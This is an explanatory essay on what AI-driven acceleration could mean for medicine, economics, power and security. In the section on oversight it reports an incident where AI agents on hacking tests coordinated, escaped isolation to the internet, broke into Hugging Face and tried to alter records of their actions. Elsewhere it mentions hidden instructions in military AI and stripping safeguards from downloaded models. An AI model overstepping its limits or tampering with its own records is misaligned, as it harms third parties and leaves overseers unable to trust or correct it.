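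The last reply is that regulators can change their rules. Amodei wants them to prepare for drugs that "work really well out of the blue" and not to be too sceptical of them. Teslo puts more weight on running more early trials and starting them sooner. She points to Australia as an example to follow, because most early trials there need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. In interviews she calls informal, industry leaders told her that trials start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States.

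In November 2025, FDA leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, which would let good results in a few patients support the approval of treatments made for individuals, like KJ's. This could greatly help children with rare mutations, but it would do much less for heart disease or Alzheimer's, where a drug's effects are harder to see in one patient.

### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He suggests that, as part of this progress, AI could make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan.

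Whether patients benefited within the decade would depend largely on how long clinical trials took. If trials stayed as slow as they are today, even drugs that AI designed on the first day would take nine years to reach patients. That would leave no time to learn from how those drugs worked in ordinary use and then develop better ones. If trials took one year in total, there would be time for three rounds of drugs in the decade.

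The number of trials would be a problem too. At the present rate of 50 approvals a year, a century would bring 5,000 new drugs. Fitting those into a decade would mean approving 500 a year, which at $2.6 billion each would cost $1.3 trillion a year. If every drug in phase 3 needed 3,000 people, as zasocitinib did, and about half of the drugs failed there, companies would have to recruit about three million volunteers each year for phase 3 alone. The world has enough people for this, but not nearly enough trial staff and hospitals equipped to run the trials. However, a century of progress might not require so many drugs. Antibiotics did more good than hundreds of lesser medicines, and AI might find a few treatments as valuable.

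Progress would most likely be fastest on diseases with simple causes and treatments whose effects appear quickly. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease each come from a fault in a single gene, and a trial can show within weeks or months whether a new antibiotic clears an infection. Heart disease, Alzheimer's and most cancers involve many parts of the body over many years, and they cause much of the illness in old age. AI could therefore cure many diseases quickly while most older people still had to wait for the cures they need.

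### Effects that only time can reveal

Trials need many patients to detect rare side effects and many years to detect delayed ones. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will have a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. For a side effect that affects one in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 people to have the same chance. AI could help organise larger trials and find cases of side effects in medical records sooner.

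Testing a drug on more patients doesn't reveal harm that takes decades to appear. Doctors began giving pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. Better science might have prevented this harm, because DES had caused tumours in mice as early as the 1930s. AI with much more knowledge of biology could give more warnings like this and explain them better. But its warnings would still be predictions, and nobody could fully check them until decades after people began taking the drug.

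Treatments for ageing would take the longest to test. If a drug let 50-year-olds live to 120, proving it directly would take 70 years. Biomarkers could suggest much sooner that the drug was working, but no one could confirm that they predict such long lives until people had lived that long.

Someone with a fatal cancer can reasonably take a drug whose effects after thirty years are unknown, and regulators already accept more uncertainty in such cases. A healthy person who might take a pill every day from the age of 40 has much more to lose. Cures for deadly diseases could therefore arrive well before medicines that prevent disease in healthy people.

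## When does greater capability fail to make life better?

Many of the world's worst problems persist even though somebody knows how to solve them. A proven cure, for example, does not help patients who cannot get it. The value of more capable AI therefore depends partly on what stands in the way of solving a problem. A rough way to find out is to imagine that everyone woke up tomorrow knowing exactly what to do about the problem, and ask what would still stop them.

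### Five kinds of obstacle

| Main obstacle | Present example | How far more intelligence helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Alzheimer's disease | A great deal, though experiments take time |
| Missing resources | Healthy food in poor countries | A lot, if it makes food cheaper to produce and deliver |
| Failure to coordinate | Overfishing | Somewhat, by making agreements easier to design and check |
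| Conflict of interest | Scarce housing, famine in wartime | Mostly where both sides could gain from a deal |
| Disagreement about values | Factory farming | It can settle facts or make the dispute matter less |

Nobody can cure Alzheimer's at any price, so the main obstacle is missing knowledge. People already know what healthy food is, but 2.69 billion could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). Processing, transport and other work after food leaves the farm account for 70% to 75% of what shoppers pay. AI could plan better delivery routes and design cheaper refrigeration, but somebody would still have to build the roads and cold stores.

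Overfishing continues because each crew gains by catching more, though all would be better off if everyone caught less. AI could monitor the boats and work out fair quotas, but the crews would still have to trust one another to keep to them. AI could also create new problems of this kind. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers who are also their customers. With ten competing firms, each keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only a tenth of the lost spending, so together they automate more than is good for them. If the owners spent half their profits on the firms' own products, the firms would behave as though there were 5.5 of them, and would still automate too much, though less than before.

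Teslo points out that people have known how to build better housing for decades, yet it costs more than ever. The obstacle is mostly a conflict of interest, since homeowners who profit from scarcity have good reason to preserve it. AI might find a deal that both sides would accept, such as one that pays existing owners out of the gains from new flats. A deal is much harder to find when one side wants the other to suffer, as in a siege.

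People disagree about factory farming partly because they disagree about how much animals matter. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) says that tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Even if AI discovered what chickens feel, people could accept its findings and still disagree about how to weigh a chicken's pain against cheap meat. AI might do more good by helping to make meat without animals, which wouldn't require people to settle that disagreement.

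Large problems usually have several of these obstacles at once. About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, but campaigners at SDG2 Advocacy Hub say this is "not because we lack food". Poverty and bad roads cause part of this hunger, and war causes some of the worst cases. *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* (Balmer, 2026) notes that 2025 was the first year in which an annual report on food crises recorded two famines, in Gaza and in Sudan. Better crops would help many hungry farmers, but they would not stop an army from blocking food deliveries.

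### Is intelligence what the world lacks?

In *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, Johnstone (2026) argues that greedy and powerful people cause humanity's problems, not a lack of intelligence. She thinks the means to fix every major problem have long existed.

This is largely true of wartime famine and partly true of extreme poverty, but false of disease. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today. Kindness and justice could not have saved him, because nobody knew how to make the drug. Johnstone also treats greed as a fixed obstacle, but new technology can change what greedy people want to do. For example, once solar power became cheaper than coal in many places, companies had a selfish reason to pollute less.

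More persuasive AI might not overcome political opposition, though some people in AI expect it to. When Teslo raised the example of housing at a dinner, an employee of an AI laboratory answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beats professional debaters on some benchmarks. But homeowners could use the same AI to defend their side, and winning a debate is easier than getting people to vote against their own financial interests. If AI could talk anyone into anything, the outcome would depend on who was using it and might not be good.

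### The long rise and Engels' pause

Greater capability has, on the whole, made life much better. Life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, and steady growth has made the average American about twenty times richer over 150 years. Hunger has fallen for three years in a row, despite wars. Ordinary people now live much longer and better than their great-grandparents did, which is evidence against the view that new technology mainly benefits the rich.

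But the gains can take a long time to reach most people. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits grew from about 20% of national income to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth century. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output, with real wages rising by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

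Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose first. The owners invested much of their profit, and once they had built enough factories and equipment, wages began to keep up with output. On this account, the pause in wage growth helped pay for the later gains, but workers who died before 1840 did not benefit from them.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes much of this. Crafts estimates that output per worker rose by about 38%, and that wages rose by 18% when measured with Allen's own price index. Other historians have estimated that wages rose by 35% or even 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their figures. He also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, and that the profits came at the expense of landowners. Workers' living standards lagged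 partly because the cotton goods they made got cheaper faster than the things they bought. The population was also growing so quickly that, by Crafts's estimate, the same growth in earlier times would have lowered wages by about a quarter.

Crafts greatly weakens the argument that the Industrial Revolution proves machines enrich owners at workers' expense. But even on his preferred figures, British workers gained less than a fifth in sixty years, and the average doesn't show the losses of those hit hardest. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) describes how several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers lost their trade within a few decades.

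In the United States, pay is again growing more slowly than output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose by 0.7%. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. In Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains mainly to a decade of earlier automation, cost-cutting and investment, so it would be a mistake to blame the gap mostly on AI.

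### Why growth has usually served people

British wages eventually caught up because factories still needed workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is the main reason economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Firms need staff and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and need most citizens to obey the law without force. Governments therefore had practical reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

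AI could remove this dependence without rebelling or even having aims of its own. If it did most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get more of their revenue from oil than from taxes. Their rulers can ignore most citizens as long as they keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes from AI companies that also used AI to run its police might not even need a loyal army.

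In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but lose their influence over what the economy produces and what the state does. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford basic necessities, even though the economy is very rich. The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their wealth to weaken the policy, much as the tobacco industry lobbied against public health for decades.

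The argument is plausible, but it probably understates the power of votes. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Neither example is conclusive, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway still taxes its citizens. Votes matter only if officials and soldiers respect the result, and a company or state that seized power could ignore elections.

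*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. Voters who noticed that they were losing power might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could also shape the culture and politics people would need to organise resistance. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. Their paper gives better evidence that the danger exists than that it is likely.

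### Wages, ownership and redistribution

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income tends to zero. Labour's share can shrink even while wages rise. If the economy grew a hundredfold while total wages doubled, for example, labour's share would drop from 60% to 1.2%.

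Most income would then go to whoever owned the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that Americans share property more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel conclude that, after full automation, only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because cheap labour would lose its value.

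Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this describes an extreme case. For labour's share to reach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or investment must stay profitable forever, however much capital exists. Scarce land could prevent that, as could chips that become obsolete within a few years. Labour's share might instead fall to 30% or 50% and stay there. Albrecht argues that as long as workers still matter, taxing capital hurts them, because investors build fewer machines and each worker then produces and earns less.

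A capital tax might hurt workers before full automation and be their main protection afterwards, so supporters and opponents of the tax could each be right about different periods. Blocking automation looks worse than redistributing its gains. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), total consumption is 18% higher with automation than without it. But low-skilled people with little wealth might still not benefit unless they own some of the capital or receive some of the gains through taxes.

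*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore favours either giving everyone a share of capital or paying a basic income out of taxes on it. Owning a share would also partly address the worry about dependence on the state, since a government can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate property. However, a country with no AI companies of its own would have little to tax or hand out. Growiec and colleagues note that its citizens would have no more access to profits that go to foreign owners than to profits kept by an autonomous AI.

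### A future as a product of several factors

A rich world that shared its wealth fairly could still go badly wrong in other ways. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how close humanity is likely to come to the best future it could feasibly achieve. They call a future a "eutopia" if it is at least 90% as good as that best future, and "mostly great" if it is at least 50% as good. A future scores 50% if it is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. A future that scores only 20% could therefore still be wonderful to live in.

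MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. Such a world might still have little value if, for example, its digital minds had moral status but people treated them as property. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a world's value may be like a product of several factors, so that one serious failure ruins the whole. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe chronic pain.

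Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds, and a future scores 80% on each. The average is 80%, but the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (These percentages measure how well things go, while those in the earlier five-step example were probabilities.) If each factor were independent and equally likely to score anywhere from 0% to 100%, the product would average about 3%.

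The multiplicative assumption fails if one good can make up for another. If the factors were added with equal weight instead, a future with four perfect scores and one zero would be worth 80% of the best possible future rather than nothing. Multiplication also makes no sense if factors can be negative, because two terrible things would multiply into something good.

The 3% figure also depends on the factors being independent, but a wise society would probably do well on most of them and a cruel one badly. If all five always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 17%. The number of factors is also rather arbitrary, since splitting "health" into physical and mental health would lower the product. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth almost nothing compared with the best.

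MacAskill and Moorhouse also give arguments that don't rely on multiplication. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a superb civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could reach some 20 billion galaxies. Many people will take that as a reason to reject such views. On more modest views, a good enough world is nearly as good as the best, so a near-best future is much easier to reach, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think most of these views have serious problems.

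People can hit even a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Greater capability would make such a target easier to hit, if enough people could agree on what to aim for.

### What would people live for in a solved world?

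In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would give life purpose if machines could do everything useful better than people. This is not much of a problem for hedonists, who think only the quality of experience matters, since people could feel wonderful without achieving anything. But many people would find a life of pure bliss empty. They think a good life also needs things like knowledge, friendship and beauty. People could still have most of these even if machines were better at everything useful.

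Another answer is that people can do difficult things for their own sake. People run marathons even though they could travel the same distance by car, and they kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Bostrom suggests that people could create artificial purposes by setting goals whose rules forbid them to let a machine do the work. A sceptic might reply that such goals are only games and that people want their efforts to make a real difference.

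Some real purposes might survive, because they depend on who does something as well as on the result. A machine could write a better wedding speech than the bride's father, but it couldn't give the speech as her father. Keeping one's own promises and carrying on a family tradition also depend on who does them. Bostrom thinks purposes like these could leave people with a good deal to do.

Technology could also change people so that they no longer wanted to be useful. That might solve the problem completely if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, but Forethought warns that people could engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives. If nobody needed surgery, former patients would be much better off, but a surgeon who loves saving lives would lose something important, and a pill that made her stop caring would not obviously give it back.

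## Which problems would have to be handled before the benefits arrive?

People will face the question of what to live for in a solved world only if they reach one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that many problems besides alignment must be handled first. They reject the common view that AI will either take over or, if aligned, solve everything else. For example, a perfectly obedient AI could still help a general seize a country.

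### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb early the next year. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have taken 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

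If technology had advanced ten times faster and people had also thought and talked ten times faster, history would have followed the same course in a tenth of the time. The danger comes from speeding up technology while people stay the same. A second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps technology at its historical pace but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions can be slower than the people in them. In 2020, the FDA held its key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

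MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this would take roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches that of humans, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would waste much of this effort, but they think enough would remain. That is true only if better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is as uncertain here as it is in AI research.

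Their century of progress is also an average across all fields. They point out that it could happen without any progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. People might therefore face a century's worth of new hazards from software and automation while still waiting for most of the cures.

### The grand challenges

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses "grand challenges" to mean developments where how well people handle them would greatly affect the value of present and future life. AI takeover is one, but most of the others could arise even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

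New weapons are the most obvious problem. A drone the size of a large beetle could hold explosives or poison and the parts needed to deliver them. One such drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and building a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. Even a defensive technology could start a war. If a nuclear power were about to complete a shield that could stop every missile, a rival might attack before it was ready, because the shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

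Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that scientists will eventually discover one and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He gives no detailed argument for this, and he thinks people's views on it depend largely on intuitions from their professional training. If he is right, alignment wouldn't be enough, because an obedient AI could find such a recipe at the request of a doomsday cult.

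Peaceful industry could do enormous damage too. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is about 5,000 times what people produce now, but an industrial explosion that doubled energy production every year would reach it in a little over twelve years.

Another problem is that nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can suffer. Their own reports would be poor evidence, because companies have a commercial reason to build companions that seem to have feelings, and also a reason to train AI to deny having any, whatever the truth is. Giving every system a vote would let whichever AI copied itself fastest decide elections, but giving AI no rights at all could permit cruelty on a huge scale.

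Space could matter sooner than it seems, because only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches Earth. A company or country with a brief technological lead could claim much of the rest, along with the metals in asteroids, and become far richer than all its rivals without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land.

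AI could also damage public reasoning by giving anyone promoting a false claim the equivalent of a large team of lawyers and lobbyists. People might respond by distrusting every argument they hear, including good advice about the other problems. But AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

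Some mistakes could become permanent. Regimes usually change in part because their supporters die or change their minds, but a government run by AI officials could copy its values exactly from one generation of officials to the next.

The list mostly describes what could go wrong and seldom estimates how likely it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall. They note that the past century was full of tragedy, yet people ended it richer and freer. Some of the problems, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, could prevent the benefits of AI from arriving at all. Others, such as bad rules for space or digital minds, would mainly affect who benefited and whether the result was good.

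### Speed, oversight and power

Chan and colleagues group the dangers of an intelligence explosion under three causes. The first is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them, which would make most of the grand challenges harder at once. The second is that people could lose the ability to oversee AI, and the third is that the checks that stop any one person or group from taking control could fail.

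Oversight weakens as people do less of the research, because they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which it had given about 1,200 of its AI agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known harm. If an AI with bad aims built its successors, it could pass those aims on.

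Chan and colleagues put more weight on losing control of AI than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, and they leave out space and digital minds. This is partly because Chan and colleagues are advising governments on what to do soon about AI research, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are trying to list everything that could shape the long-term future. Both papers treat the concentration of power as a danger even if AI always obeys people.

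### How the checks on power could fail

Checks on power fail once one person or group can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. With an automated army, a would-be dictator would no longer depend on soldiers and would have new ways to carry out a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an insider could plant hidden instructions in military AI, or that a leader already in office could use military AI to stay in power. They think a leading AI company might even be able to build its own army during an industrial explosion.

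Each branch of government checks the others partly by keeping up with them. A president with thousands of AI lawyers could issue complicated orders faster than legislators could read them or judges could hear challenges to them. Human officials who receive an illegal order can resign or tell a journalist. AI officials might have instructions to obey both the president and the constitution, and somebody would have to decide in advance what they should do when the two conflicted.

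Employees are an important check within AI companies because the companies depend on their work. Researchers can refuse to help with something dangerous, or leave together. They would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs, so a chief executive who now has to persuade hundreds of experts might no longer need their agreement. Competitors are another check, but a company with a large lead could buy up the best sites for power plants, file patents on an unprecedented scale and help write the regulations for everyone else. It could also use a model to influence politicians before outsiders knew the model existed.

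Faster research could turn one country's modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps first in hacking. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack the leader while they still could, so the fear of losing a race could cause a war even if neither side wanted to conquer the other.

The best counterargument is that technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. With a lag that short, rivals, courts and journalists would soon have similar tools, so nobody would stay far ahead for long.

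But four months would mean much more in an intelligence explosion. If AI progressed ten times as fast as today, a rival four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap in this way and make it more likely that the leader takes everything. The lag could shrink, since copying is usually easier than inventing, or grow if companies kept their best models to themselves. A rival would also need chips. With the same model but a hundredth of the computing power, it could run only about a hundredth as many copies.

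Wide access to advanced AI protects people from tyrants, but it could also give terrorists better weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have access to advanced AI but not to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. This compromise is sensible when people use AI through a company's website, but it is much harder to enforce once they can download a model and remove its safeguards.

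### When threats arrive before remedies

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person. Equal progress in design could therefore leave people less safe for years.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a new weapon is 20 years of research away, and the defence against it needs four years of research, then eight years to build factories and distribute equipment.

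| What AI speeds up | Weapon possible after | Defence ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 12 years | Defence 8 years early |
| Everything, tenfold | 2 years | 1.2 years | Defence about 10 months early |
| Research only, tenfold | 2 years | 8.4 years | Defence more than 6 years late |

In the last row, the defence arrives sooner than it would without AI, but people are still in danger for more than six years. Speeding up the research further would hardly help, as Amdahl's law implies. People would have to do much of the building and distribution before the acceleration began. For some threats, they could start without knowing exactly what was coming, since good masks, ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air and systems for detecting new diseases would work against many germs.

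Remedies can keep up with some threats. Some technologies favour the defender, richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and AI could speed up work on AI safety. Ord nevertheless thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, because safety research, company decisions and public understanding would all have to keep up with capability. His argument is strongest for threats whose remedies depend on human agreement or physical work.

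### What happened in software security

Software should be a favourable case for defenders. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can work at full speed on both attack and defence, so remedies might keep pace with threats. Events in 2026 tested this idea.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners soon found more security flaws than people could repair. The backlog is worst in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because its maintainers are often volunteers. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some innocent reasons for the low number, such as uncounted patches and the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. It also acknowledges that the reports were adding to an overloaded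 system and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog was larger by 2 November, according to the public count from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
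| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Most of the 37,966 are still unchecked, so they may not all be real flaws. Many reports also went to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed list, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so, like Anthropic, it has a commercial interest in the subject.

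VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" because so few of the flaws had patches. He also objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details.

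One project shows how the backlog affects the people who have to clear it. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes maintaining radare2, a program with more than a million lines of code, mostly alone and as a hobby. One night pancake received an email with 372 AI-written reports of flaws. They were clear and detailed, and pancake found no false alarms among them. The project's rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours. Other maintainers have received worse reports. VulnCheck says the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34.

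Companies can patch flaws much faster when they control the code and pay people to maintain it. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The delay in patching open-source software therefore comes less from technical difficulty than from a shortage of people with the time and authority to approve changes. AI can propose repairs, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything else.

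Human disagreement can delay repairs, as it did in the emergency over PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of PHP's two critical flaws to a security audit in 2024. Work on a repair stalled and restarted for months. PHP's engineers needed to reach a consensus, but they worried that the possible repairs would break other software or create new weaknesses. Few of them knew that part of the code well, and nobody had yet found a way to take over a computer through the flaw.

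*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers working with AI turned old bugs in PHP into working attacks in 2026. PHP's developers became seriously alarmed in August and released fixes on 21 October. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes were released. Both accounts can be true, because the defenders had a head start but used all of it before the fixes were ready.

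Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking. Five days later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The reports disagree about how serious the attacks became, but the response at least suggests that institutions can act fast once they are frightened enough.

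Software security gives some support to Chan and colleagues, because defenders had AI too and used it to find the PHP flaws early. It also shows that people can delay the defence even when the whole problem is digital. These delays are becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, keeping a flaw secret while preparing the repair gives defenders less time than it used to.

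The long-term outlook for software security may still be good. Anthropic expects AI to help developers catch flaws before they release their programs, which would make hacking much rarer. The difficult period comes before that, while AI finds old flaws faster than people repair them.

### Fewer chances to learn

People often learn to control a technology by watching it go wrong on a small scale. The first ban on most nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers had already built hydrogen bombs. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to learn this way. It could also bring larger jumps between models, which Ord points out would give society fewer moderately powerful systems to learn from.

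Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. At today's pace, ten years of progress would be spread over 40 releases. If progress became ten times as fast and the company kept the same schedule, those ten years of progress would come in four releases, each containing two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A fault that would have caused minor trouble in one of the 36 skipped models might first appear in a system capable of doing great harm.

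The Hugging Face incident was one such useful lesson. The agents could break out of the test but could not hide what they had done. If OpenAI had gone straight to a much more capable system, investigators might have found less evidence.

Companies could avoid some of this loss by pausing to test intermediate versions, or by releasing models more often. AI could also help people work out what went wrong and why. But laboratory tests miss problems that appear only when millions of people use a system, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to stop and study a model it could replace within weeks. The public would learn even less if the company used its best models only for its own research.

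### Are these problems neglected?

A problem can be well known and still neglected if few people are working on it. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that few important decision-makers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. That is less true now. Olson notes that the people behind the warning from Chan and colleagues include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. Industry leaders clearly know about the dangers, so ignorance alone can't explain a lack of preparation.

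Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This is good evidence that capability gets an enormous amount of money, but they give no matching total for AI safety, biological defence or emergency planning, so their figure can't show how little that work gets. Some spending also serves both purposes, since a tool that finds software flaws can help to defend software or attack it.

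Work has begun on several of the problems. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the European Union has a code of practice. Some companies voluntarily publish figures on the share of their research that AI does. In May, Anthropic was still withholding its most capable hacking models from the public because no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. It also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with the large number of reports.

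These efforts have gaps. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what companies must report. A government could therefore learn of an intelligence explosion only after it was well under way. Chan and colleagues also call for more money for medical defences against biological threats, but do not estimate how much more is needed.

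The less familiar problems seem to be the most neglected. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that almost nobody had tried to work out what legal protections digital minds should have. The last major international agreement on space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to negotiate new agreements by about 2027. They considered AI takeover better known than these problems, but still far too neglected.

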